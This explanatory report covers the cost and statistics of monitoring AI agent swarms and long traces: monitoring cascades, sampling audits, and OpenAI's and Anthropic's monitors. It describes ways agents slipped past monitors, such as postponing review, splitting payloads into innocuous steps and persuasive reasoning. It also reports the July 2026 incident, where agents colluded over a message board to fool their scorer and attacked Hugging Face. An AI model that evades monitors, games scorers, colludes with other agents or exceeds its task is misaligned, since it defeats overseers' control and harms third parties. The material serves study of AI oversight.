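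Long inputs also take more computation per token, because a standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. Reading the long trace once takes about 500 billion comparisons, versus 8.5 billion for the hundred windows with summaries. Many newer models reduce the number of comparisons by limiting how far back some of their layers compare tokens.

### What caching saves

For each token it reads, a model computes numbers that depend only on that token and the ones before it. The software can cache these numbers and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. Reuse still takes some compute and a lot of memory, so suppose a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one.

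| What the monitor reads | Tokens read, with instructions | Equivalent cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Long trace, once at the end | 1.002 million | 1.002 million |
| Long trace, from the start every 10,000 tokens | 50.7 million | 6.0 million |
| Long trace, in 10,000-token windows with summaries | 1.3 million | 1.1 million |
| Short episodes, one at a time | 3.0 million | 1.2 million |
| Short episodes, in batches of ten | 1.2 million | 1.02 million |
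| Short episodes, every pair | 2.0 billion | 650 million |

Caching makes it much more practical to reread a long trace from the start. It also removes most of the reason to batch short episodes, since the monitor can process the instructions once and reuse the result for every episode. Caching helps less when the monitor compares episodes in pairs. If it reads episode A and then episode B, the cached results for B depend on A, so it has to process B again to compare B with C.

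The savings depend on the instructions coming first and the log following in its original order. If the developer puts something new at the top of each request, such as the current time, the software can't reuse anything after it.

### What summaries and batches miss

A monitor that works from summaries can lose a fact before it becomes important. In the earlier example, an agent finds an account with no spending limit at token 40,000 and uses it at token 700,000. The monitor would update its summary 66 times between those points. If each update had a 99% chance of keeping the fact, the fact would survive all 66 only about half the time. Choosing which facts to keep is hard, because an account with no spending limit may be ordinary until somebody uses it.

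A monitor that reuses the agent's own summaries saves the compute needed to write new ones, but it would miss whatever the agent left out. Writing its own summaries would take the monitor about 100,000 tokens for the whole trace.

A different weakness of batching is that related episodes rarely end up together. If the developer forms batches of ten at random, two particular episodes have only a 0.9% chance of being in the same one. If one agent copies a customer list into a folder and another publishes the folder, the monitor would probably never see the two episodes together. One episode can also affect the verdict on the others in its batch, for instance if it includes a message to the monitor that all ten have passed inspection.

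Grouping episodes by what they touched would work better. A simple program could list the files, accounts and recipients involved in each episode, using perhaps 50 tokens per episode. The whole list would be 50,000 tokens, short enough for a single check. The monitor could then read in full only the episodes that shared something, such as the folder with the customer list. This uses far fewer tokens than comparing every pair, but it would miss a connection that the program did not record, such as a password hidden in an innocent-looking sentence.

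### Monitoring cascades

Because most activity is harmless, a developer can use a monitoring cascade, a cheap check on all activity that passes selected cases to costlier checks. With a classifier that covers everything, a reviewer that examines what the classifier flags, and an investigator for the most suspicious cases, the overhead is:

c = c₀ + f₁·c₁ + f₂·c₂

Here c₀ is the classifier's compute as a share of the monitored compute. A share f₁ of all activity reaches the reviewer, and a share f₂ reaches the investigator. The reviewer uses c₁ times the compute that produced the activity it examines, and c₂ is the same ratio for the investigator.

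In an invented case, the classifier costs 1%. It sends 10% of activity to a reviewer that uses as much compute as the agent did, and 0.5% of all activity goes on to an investigator that uses 20 times as much:

1% + 10% × 1 + 0.5% × 20 = 21%

Investigating 0.5% of the activity accounts for almost half of the total overhead. Investigating all of it would mean an overhead of 2,000%. If false alarms led the classifier to flag 30% of activity instead of 10%, the total would rise to 41%, even if no more cases reached the investigator.

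A cascade can also miss a case at any stage. If the classifier passes on 95% of the bad cases, the reviewer passes on 90% of those, and the investigator confirms 90% of what it receives, the cascade catches only 77% overall. This is a reason to set the classifier to flag too much rather than too little.

The classifier can use very little compute if it works on activations that the model has already computed. The simplest classifier multiplies each number in an activation vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a vector of 8,192 numbers, this takes about 16,000 operations per token, less than a ten-millionth of what a model with 100 billion active parameters needs to produce the token. Collecting the activations is harder, because saving those from just one layer would take about 16 gigabytes for a million tokens. It therefore makes sense to run the classifier while the model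 is writing.

Such classifiers need no written instructions, so they cost the same per token in one long trace as in a thousand short episodes. They may also be able to detect fairly complicated behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes classifiers for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and says its classifiers can detect the behaviour efficiently and in real time.

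The two arrangements differ more in token use once the classifier has flagged something. Suppose it raises ten alarms in a million tokens. If each alarm is in a separate short episode, the reviewer can read all ten episodes, along with its instructions, in 30,000 tokens. In the long trace, reading a 10,000-token window and a summary for each alarm takes 130,000 tokens, and reading the entire trace for each alarm takes 10 million before caching. Short episodes keep token use low only if the episode that set off the alarm also contains the explanation for it.

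### OpenAI's 20% overhead

OpenAI runs a cascade of this kind. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) estimates the cascade's overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this share varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads. At that time, OpenAI required the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

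This estimate is close to the invented 21% only by coincidence. OpenAI did not publish the share of activity that reaches each stage, or separate figures for long and short runs, so its estimate does not show which kind of run costs more to monitor.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, divides the system into four layers, followed by a human response. NDTV Profit and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describe what each layer does:

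- Activation probes, which are lightweight classifiers, look for worrying patterns inside the model. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of the activity they clear to the next layer.
- A reviewer based on a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It has the same context that the agent had when it acted.
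- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can check what an evaluation was for and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security incidents and for misbehaviour that is worth studying but may not be urgent.
- For sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs, other system data and past incidents.

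The outside logs matter because a transcript may be incomplete. For example, if an agent starts a script that later contacts a server, the network log would record the connection even if the agent never mentions it.

OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and the internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the activation probes and go directly to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. In the invented cascade, skipping the classifier would mean that the reviewer examined all activity, raising the overhead from 21% to 110%. To bring it back to 21%, the developer would need a reviewer that cost only about 11% as much as the work it examined. Such differences could be one reason OpenAI's overhead varies so much between workloads.

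For these two kinds of work, the reviewer's checks at each summary need not involve much rereading. If an agent summarised its work every 130,000 tokens, as in the AI Security Institute's tests, the reviewer would read the million-token trace only about once across all these checks. Checks at the end of each turn could add much more reading. With a hundred evenly spaced turns, the reviewer would read an average of about 65,000 tokens at each check, or 6.5 million in total before caching.

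Checking only at such moments saves compute but can leave some activity unreviewed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system. According to Diario TI, they found that the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone review indefinitely. About 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed because the system did not check when agents summarised their contexts. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses the two groups found.

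The same 20% can also cost very different amounts, depending on how much of its work a company monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose this share. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference compute, the overhead would be 10% of the total. A spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers. Coverage has since grown. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

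### Cheaper monitors

A developer can also save money by using a weaker model as the monitor. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic does this for its internal use of Claude and reviews only a sample of some of the traffic. When a METR researcher tested part of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, very basic attempts at manipulation fooled the monitors. Stronger monitors might have been fooled too, but the result is a reason to test a cheap monitor against an agent that is trying to get past it.

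OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from optimising the monitor's instructions for Sol. Rewriting the instructions for another model might therefore narrow the gap without making each check more expensive.

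Giving the monitor less to read also cuts costs. Leaving out the chain of thought usually wouldn't be worth the savings, since monitors did much better with it in OpenAI's tests. But METR found an exception in an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Diario TI, a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when it could not. The model's justifications may have persuaded the monitor that the actions were acceptable. This is only one incident, and a monitor that flags half of all actions may raise many false alarms elsewhere. A developer could run the monitor with and without the chain of thought only on suspicious cases and investigate when the results differ, which would cost less than doing so on everything.

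### Human review

The 20% figure includes compute but not the time of the people who respond to alarms, which is much harder to increase. A company can buy more chips to process more transcripts, but it can't quickly train people who know its systems well enough to judge whether an agent's behaviour was harmless.

Suppose the invented cascade monitors a thousand slots that are always running short episodes. They complete 360,000 episodes an hour, and 0.5% of them, or 1,800, reach the investigator. Without the investigator, reading those 1,800 at three minutes each would take 90 people working without a break. If the investigator clears 99% of them, one person can read the remaining 18 in just under an hour. The investigator uses nearly half of the cascade's compute, but it reduces the human work by a factor of a hundred.

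The same calculation for a thousand parallel long traces gives the same result if the reviewer only has to read the flagged 10,000-token windows. There are fewer windows than episodes, but each takes half an hour to read. Long traces take much longer to review if she has to know what happened earlier. Reading back from a random point to the start of a million-token trace takes about 25 hours on average, so in practice she would have to rely on a search or a summary. Connected short episodes can take just as long to review if she has to trace a message back through hundreds of agents.

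OpenAI's arrangements suggest that people are already the tighter constraint. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep the company from paging staff around the clock for every workload. Only alerts from its most advanced training runs can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other work reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex traffic. In the external deployments it monitors, OpenAI does not routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the system can pause a conversation, it gives the user the information to review instead, so customers do part of the review work.

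Other companies face the same problem of sorting through alarms. METR found that human review at Anthropic was days behind. Google DeepMind used a prototype to review about a million tasks by coding agents, and Diario TI reports that most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeager agents rather than hostile intent. A mistake such as deleting the wrong folder may still need a person's attention, so developers can't save reviewers' time by ignoring every case without bad intent. They could send routine mistakes to the team that owns the agent and reserve security staff for attempts to get around a restriction.

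## Auditing many episodes by sampling

Reviewers who can't read every episode can read a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. What they learn depends on how many episodes are bad, what share they read, and how often they recognise a bad one.

### The chance of catching a bad episode

Suppose an audit gives every episode the same chance *r* of being read, and a reviewer who reads a bad episode recognises it with probability *s*. The audit catches any particular bad episode with probability *s·r* and misses it with probability 1 − *s·r*. If there are *d* bad episodes, and catching one does not affect the chance of catching another, the audit misses them all with probability (1 − *s·r*)^*d*. Therefore:

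chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *s·r*)^*d*

The table shows the results for an audit that reads 5% of episodes.

| Bad episodes | Reviewer recognises every bad episode (*s* = 1) | Reviewer recognises 80% (*s* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 14 | 51% | 44% |
| 59 | 95% | 91% |
| 74 | 98% | 95% |

The formula is approximate because auditors usually read a fixed number of episodes. In the million-token example, an auditor who reads exactly 50 of the thousand episodes would catch at least one of 14 bad ones 51.5% of the time, while the formula gives 51.2%.

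Since *s* and *r* only appear multiplied together, training reviewers to recognise 80% of bad episodes instead of 40% helps as much as doubling the sample. The total number of episodes isn't in the formula, so a 5% audit is as likely to catch one of 14 bad episodes among 360,000 as among 1,000, but auditing the larger set takes far more work. A thousand slots kept busy with short episodes complete 360,000 an hour, and reading 5% of those at three minutes each would take 900 hours.

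### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a team reads 1,000 of that hour's 360,000 episodes and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all the episodes were bad, and the team recognised every bad one it read, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)^1,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the episodes were bad, but there could still be up to about 1,080 bad episodes in the hour.

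In general, the upper limit after *n* clean episodes is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it to limit how common a side effect could be when it never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that treating the limit as the actual frequency can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. Likewise, 1,080 is the highest plausible number of bad episodes given the sample, and the true number may be zero.

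The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every bad episode in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that recorded no harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If reviewers recognise only 80% of bad episodes, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 1,000), or 0.375%, which is about 1,350 bad episodes an hour.

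To lower the limit to ten bad episodes an hour, the team would need to read 108,000 episodes, or 30% of everything the swarm did, and find no bad ones. Greater confidence also requires a larger sample. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses the same calculation with a 1% chance of error instead of the usual 5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more then takes 459 clean episodes instead of 299.

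The rule of three is too cautious when reviewers read nearly everything. If they read 950 of 1,000 episodes and would recognise any bad one, they have only a 5% chance of missing a lone bad episode, yet the rule would still allow for three. A swarm that runs once for ten seconds is small enough to audit this way, in about 48 hours of reading.

### False alarms

An automated monitor can read all 360,000 episodes, but its false alarms take up reviewers' time. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless episodes, it raises about 360 false alarms an hour. At three minutes each, clearing them would take 18 people working continuously.

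Most of what those people read would be harmless. If ten episodes an hour are bad and the monitor catches eight, only eight of its 368 alarms are correct. Reviewers who see 45 false alarms for each correct one may start dismissing alarms without reading them properly, which would lower *s*.

Running the monitor on a random 5% of episodes would reduce false alarms to 18 an hour, but it would catch an average of only 0.4 bad episodes an hour instead of eight. The share of alarms that are correct would stay the same. A second check on the flagged episodes, as in a monitoring cascade, does better. If it clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the correct ones, people have about 25 episodes an hour to read, seven of them bad.

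### Faults that copies share

Sampling often works better when the episodes come from copies of one model, because the copies tend to share faults. Suppose the model skips a security check whenever its task involves a database, and 100 of the thousand episodes involve one. A 5% audit would almost certainly include at least one of those episodes, and the reviewer could then search the logs for the other database tasks.

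A fault in a shared environment can be just as informative, because investigating one model's behaviour can expose a problem with other models' results. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) describe a tool that helps people find unusual behaviour in large sets of agent records. They used it on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents have to rewrite code that the testers have removed. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, kept looking through the project's version history, where it could still copy the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and the scores of four other models also fell.

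A reviewer's mistakes can also be correlated across episodes. The formula is then too optimistic, because it treats each bad episode as an independent chance for her to notice the problem. Suppose she has an 80% chance of understanding a certain trick, and recognises it every time if she understands it and never if she doesn't. With 74 bad episodes and a 5% sample, her chance of catching at least one is 78%, not the 95% the formula gives. Reading more episodes could not raise it above 80%.

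Zhong and colleagues found a failure of this kind in an automated judge, Claude Opus 4.6. They showed it an agent searching a project's history for the official fix to the problem the agent was supposed to solve. The judge classified the search as routine, and identified the problem only after receiving a report that described it. Without the report, it might well have cleared every episode in which an agent did this, however many it read.

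Finding one case can help reviewers recognise others. When Zhong and colleagues added examples found with their tool to the judges' instructions, the weaker judges improved by up to 6.5 percentage points on a measure of how reliably they rank bad behaviour above good. After an audit, developers could similarly give the monitor each new fault as an example and run it again on old records.

### Rare triggers and one-off disasters

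Random sampling often misses a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. For example, a model that deletes records only when a customer's name contains a particular character might do so once in 360,000 episodes. An audit of a random 5% of episodes would miss it 95% of the time.

If the fault recurs once an hour and the audit continues, the chance of having caught it rises to 51% after 14 hours and 95% after 59 hours. That may be soon enough for a formatting error, but not if an agent publishes a company's passwords, because the first occurrence does most of the damage. To prevent harm like this, a developer needs to check every episode before the action takes effect.

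Developers can also look for rare faults by trying to provoke them. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine use. OpenAI gives auditing agents considerable computing power to vary tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can show that a fault exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary work, because the auditors chose the conditions to bring it out.

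Sampling also cannot detect misbehaviour in activity that it excludes. Diario TI reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. Because none of that activity was sampled, the chance of detection was zero however many agents took part.

### Harm that no single episode shows

Some harms consist entirely of episodes that are each acceptable on their own. Anthropic encountered this problem in October 2024, when it released computer use, a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer by clicking and typing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertisers.

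A reviewer who reads one of these episodes sees an ordinary click and correctly judges it harmless by itself. In the formula, *d* is zero, so a reviewer who read every episode separately would still find nothing. The same is true if agents deliberately divide a harmful job among themselves.

Auditors can get around this by sampling something larger than an episode. For a click farm, they could choose a customer account and look at everything it did that day. For software, they could choose a finished feature and examine all the episodes that contributed to it.

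*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies. An independent auditor would select an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to stop developing it until they could. The auditor would select the work by its purpose and effect, even if hundreds of agents had produced it in parallel. These audits would test people's understanding rather than the agents' actions, but they would group together episodes that a random sample would probably separate.

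Sampling larger units means there are fewer to choose from. If the thousand episodes are split evenly among 20 features, a 5% audit examines all 50 episodes of one feature. If one feature has a hidden flaw, the audit has only a 5% chance of choosing that feature, but a much better chance of recognising the flaw if it does.

### Sampling passages from one long trace

Auditors can sample 5% of one long trace by dividing its million tokens into a thousand passages and reading 50 at random. If they sampled the trace as a single unit, they would read all of it or, 95% of the time, none of it. The formula still applies to passages, with *d* as the number that contain evidence of the problem. If there are 14 and the auditors recognise any they read, they have a 51% chance of finding at least one, which may be enough to reject the whole run.

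But she is less likely to recognise them without the surrounding text. If she reads a passage in which an agent deletes a database, she can't tell whether the agent made a backup earlier, which would make the deletion look fine. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes an agent that OpenAI caught trying to get around an "Access is denied" error. The agent built a payload in small steps so that none looked obviously problematic. Someone who read only one of those steps might have had almost no chance of recognising what the agent was doing.

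If missing context lowers *s* to 0.2, the chance of finding at least one of the 14 passages drops from 51% to 13%. For a 95% chance, the trace would have to contain 299 incriminating passages, nearly a third of the total.

Context helps a reviewer recognise problems but leaves her time for fewer passages. A 1,000-token summary of the run so far would double the reading for each passage, so she could check only 25 in the same time. The summary is worth reading if it more than doubles her chance of recognising a problem. For example, if it raises *s* from 0.2 to 0.8, her chance of catching one of the 14 rises from 13% to 25%.

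She could instead read longer stretches of the original trace. Five stretches of 10,000 tokens contain as much text as 50 short passages, and each provides more context. But incriminating passages often occur close together, since an agent may spend 14,000 consecutive tokens working around a restriction and then return to its task. Those 14 passages would fall within two or three of the hundred stretches, so a random sample of five would include at least one of those stretches only 10% to 14% of the time.

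Sampling therefore suits the swarm better, provided that each short episode contains everything she needs to judge it.

### Choosing the riskier episodes

When reviewers sample episodes at random, they spend most of their time on ones that could have done little damage. With risk-weighted sampling, they read a larger share of the episodes that seem more dangerous, such as those in which an agent made a payment or changed its own permissions.

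Suppose 100 of the thousand episodes involve payments and the reviewers can read 50 in total. They choose 40 from the payment group and ten from the other 900. If ten episodes are bad, their chance of catching at least one depends on where those ten are:

| Where the ten bad episodes are | 5% of all episodes at random | 40 with payments and 10 without |
|---|---|---|
| Eight with payments, two without | 40% | 98% |
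| All ten without payments | 40% | 11% |

Weighting the sample toward the episodes reviewers think are most dangerous helps a great deal if they are right, but it does considerably worse than random sampling if they are wrong. Reading some of the other episodes at random gives them a chance to discover the mistake.

They also have to correct for the weighting when they estimate how common a problem is. Because they read 40 of the 100 payment episodes, each bad one they find there represents 2.5 bad episodes, while each one they find among the other episodes represents 90. Finding a single bad episode among the others can therefore change the estimate greatly, which makes it very uncertain if the reviewers read only ten of them.

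A reviewer who doesn't know what makes an episode risky can look for behaviour that is common in one group and rare in another. Zhong and colleagues' tool breaks each agent's record into single actions and has a language model summarise them without task-specific details. It then places similar actions near each other on a map. Areas where one model or task produces unusually many actions stand out, and a person decides whether they are suspicious. In one case, only 79 of 4,006 actions involved searching the version history, but they formed a visible cluster.

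In tests on three sets of records, following the tool's recommended order led to a confirmed problem within about four actions on average. Random sampling took between 6 and 91. Choosing actions only because they differed from one another did worse than random sampling on all three sets. The tool needed to compare groups on only one set, where it took about 62 actions without the comparison instead of four. On the other two, it did about as well without it.

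The method needs a suitable comparison. If every copy in a swarm takes the same improper shortcut, nothing stands out within the swarm, so the developer would need records from another model or another version of the task. Many differences are also harmless, since two models may search a file in different ways. The tests measured the effort needed to find the first example of faults that had already left many traces, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would find a single disastrous action.

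### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic's method for monitoring computer use addresses harm spread over many interactions through hierarchical summaries. A language model first summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries. The first stage can reduce hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred tokens that describe what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window, so the model can write a report on a user's overall activity. A report describing 500 requests to click the same advertisement would make a click farm much easier to spot.

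The model also assigns each report a level of harm, following guidance with examples, and Anthropic uses these levels to decide what people should read. The model cites representative interactions so reviewers can check its conclusions. Anthropic told the model to flag plainly harmful activity even if the guidance didn't mention it, and the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the guidance didn't explicitly cover.

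At launch, reviewers first read the model's report. If they agreed that it indicated a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions. The random sample matters because the model chose which interactions to cite, and it would probably choose ones that supported its account.

Staff working with Sumers and colleagues compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. These rates don't directly give *s*, because most of what a summary has to preserve is ordinary, and a summary that omits one strange instruction may be complete in every other respect. Reviewers also had no reason to read the originals when a report looked harmless, so the procedure could not measure how often the reports missed something.

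Summaries save less reading when the episodes are short. Summarizing a 200,000-token interaction in 300 tokens cuts the text by more than 99%, but summarizing a 1,000-token episode in 300 tokens cuts it by only 70%. Even if each report combined 300 episodes, the busy swarm's overseers would receive 1,200 reports an hour and would have to use the harm levels to choose which to read.

Grouping by user works for a click farm run from one account. If the operator spread the clicks over 500 accounts, each account's report would contain almost nothing, and the overseer would have to group the summaries by advertisement instead. Anthropic uses a separate system, Clio, to look for patterns across many users.

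### OpenAI's random 5% check

One way to learn what a filter misses is to sample what it has cleared. At OpenAI, a language-model reviewer also checks a random 5% of the activity that the company's activation probes clear, NDTV Profit reports. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

If the probes miss 14 bad episodes, this check has about a 51% chance of including at least one. It works better for estimating how many bad episodes the probes miss over time. Each one the reviewer finds in the sample suggests that the probes missed about 20, or 25 if the reviewer recognises only 80% of bad episodes. Finding three in a day would suggest that the probes had missed 60 to 75.

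The check adds little overhead compared with sending everything to the reviewer. In the hypothetical cascade with a 21% overhead, the classifier clears 90% of activity, and reviewing 5% of the cleared activity would raise the overhead to 25.5%, not counting any further investigations. However, the check misses any fault that the reviewer also fails to recognise.

Where activity skips the probes and the reviewer examines all of it, the chance of catching a single bad episode is simply *s*.

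### Near-complete coverage

In March 2026, OpenAI described nearly complete monitoring of its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agents' full conversations, including their chains of thought and tool use. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly in custom or local setups. Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories.

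About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. If the total was 20 million trajectories, about one in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. A 0.1% false-alarm rate would have produced 20,000 alerts, so a monitor on this scale must have a much lower rate.

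The uncovered 0.1% could still matter. It amounts to 20,000 of 20 million trajectories, and local setups may differ from the rest in ways that make misbehaviour more likely. METR and Redwood Research later found a gap in the monitoring of Codex, which suggests that coverage can also drop without anyone noticing.

With coverage this high, the bigger uncertainty is how many bad cases the monitor misses. If it detected half of all serious scheming, finding none would make five or more cases unlikely, but if it detected only 1%, there could have been almost 300 without an alert. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary traffic.

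Encouragingly, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that nobody had reported. But employees report what they notice, so the reported cases were probably among the easier ones to recognise. Planting known examples of subtle misbehaviour in ordinary traffic would be a harder test and give OpenAI a direct estimate of *s* for those kinds of misbehaviour.

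## Whether separate episodes stay separate

If episodes can pass information to one another, a reviewer may have to read several of them to understand a single action. The episodes also lose much of the benefit of starting with a fresh context.

This suggests a third view, in which the choice between one long trace and many short episodes matters less than whether instances can communicate and whether overseers have a joint record. A joint record covers every instance and whatever passed between them. An overseer can judge isolated instances one at a time, whatever their length. Connected instances are harder to judge, but a joint record lets her follow a plan from one agent to the next. The worst mistake is to assume wrongly that instances are isolated, because then nobody keeps a joint record or looks for a plan that spans several transcripts.

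### How shared storage joins short contexts

Suppose a company handles refunds in short episodes, and every agent can read and write a shared file of tips. One agent writes that nobody reviews refunds below $50. Another has a $400 claim to settle before the end of the day, so it pays ten refunds of $40 and notes in the file that this avoids the wait for approval. A third agent reads both tips and uses the same method to pay a claim that a reviewer would have refused.

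The first transcript contains a true remark about the rules, and the second contains an impatient shortcut. The third shows an agent following what looks like company practice, and includes the tips but not the reasoning that led to them. The scheme grew over three episodes, much as it might have over three hours of one long run, except that no single transcript contains all of it.

Limiting each episode's length then no longer limits the length of the whole process. In an hour of the busy swarm from the million-token example, a tip could pass through 360 successive episodes in one slot, each building on the last, and agents in the other 999 slots could also read it.

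Even a list of recent downloads can carry information between agents, so a developer has to check that episodes are isolated. One way is to give each episode a random code that appears nowhere else, then search all the other transcripts for it. A match proves that information crossed between episodes, but finding no match is weaker evidence of isolation, since an agent could pass on an idea without the code.

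A joint record also lets a monitor check for connections using far fewer tokens. Comparing every pair of the thousand episodes would take about 2 billion tokens. If the record shows that only 2,000 pairs exchanged anything, reading those pairs takes about 8 million. The monitor may still have to follow longer chains of exchanges, but it can use the record to find them.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

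The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work alone. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist went to OpenAI to study what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks them to break into test software through a specified weakness. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them often looked for ways to cheat.

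All the agents installed software from the same internal service. Wijk and colleagues explain that the service did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could notice one another. On 8 July, one agent turned part of the service into a message board. More than 50 others joined within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

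Even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000 agents, those 1,200 would have been 6% of the total, so a fairly small breach of isolation was enough to produce a large joint effort.

The group mainly wanted to fool the program that scored their work. Agents believed that this scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, though Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the group's research on fooling the scorer, and seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

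One agent became an important coordinator, sending out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments in 30 randomly chosen trajectories, and 9 of those trajectories led back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%. Even 15% is a lot of influence for one agent to have over others that were meant to be separate from it.

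Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would produce information for the rest. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left. A reviewer who had only a volunteer's actions would see an agent ruining its own work for no apparent benefit. If she also had the agents' messages, she could identify the recruiter, the purpose of the experiment and the agents that used the result. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone.

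OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, but many of the new agents did not start from scratch, because they found the board and what earlier agents had learned. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated soon took part in it.

An overseer could have discovered that isolation had failed by reading individual agents' chains of thought, without the joint record. Agents often wrote with great excitement about finding the board, and one wrote, "We've found other agents!" A random 5% of all the agents would have included about 60 that used the board, so a monitor would have had many chances to notice. The joint record was necessary to work out what the agents were doing together and who was directing them.

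These agents' transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens each, and some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. In terms of the million-token example, they were many long traces running side by side. The incident therefore tests isolation but provides no direct evidence about short episodes. A ten-second episode would have had much less time to find a way to contact other agents. Once a board exists, though, reading it may take only one tool call, so short episodes could still be vulnerable if an earlier agent or the instructions pointed them to it.

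The result may also depend on the model. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to sometimes collaborate with other agents, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. The investigation did not test this.

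Rao, in *walter mitty effects in ai incident*, contrasts people who describe the incident as an early machine civilisation with security sceptics who see poorly sandboxed software, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. The sceptics' account explains well how the agents came into contact, but it explains less about why hundreds of them then took on work for one another. The reason matters to anyone relying on a model to stay within its own task when a barrier fails.

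External storage can link separate runs in the same way. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a small public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared answers to web-lookup tasks. Its writers believe this was a different swarm. In such a case, the only full record of the messages may be on a third party's server, where the owner can delete it.

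### Reconstructing what the agents did

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. If each transcript had been only a million tokens long, one person reading 250 words per minute would have needed about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

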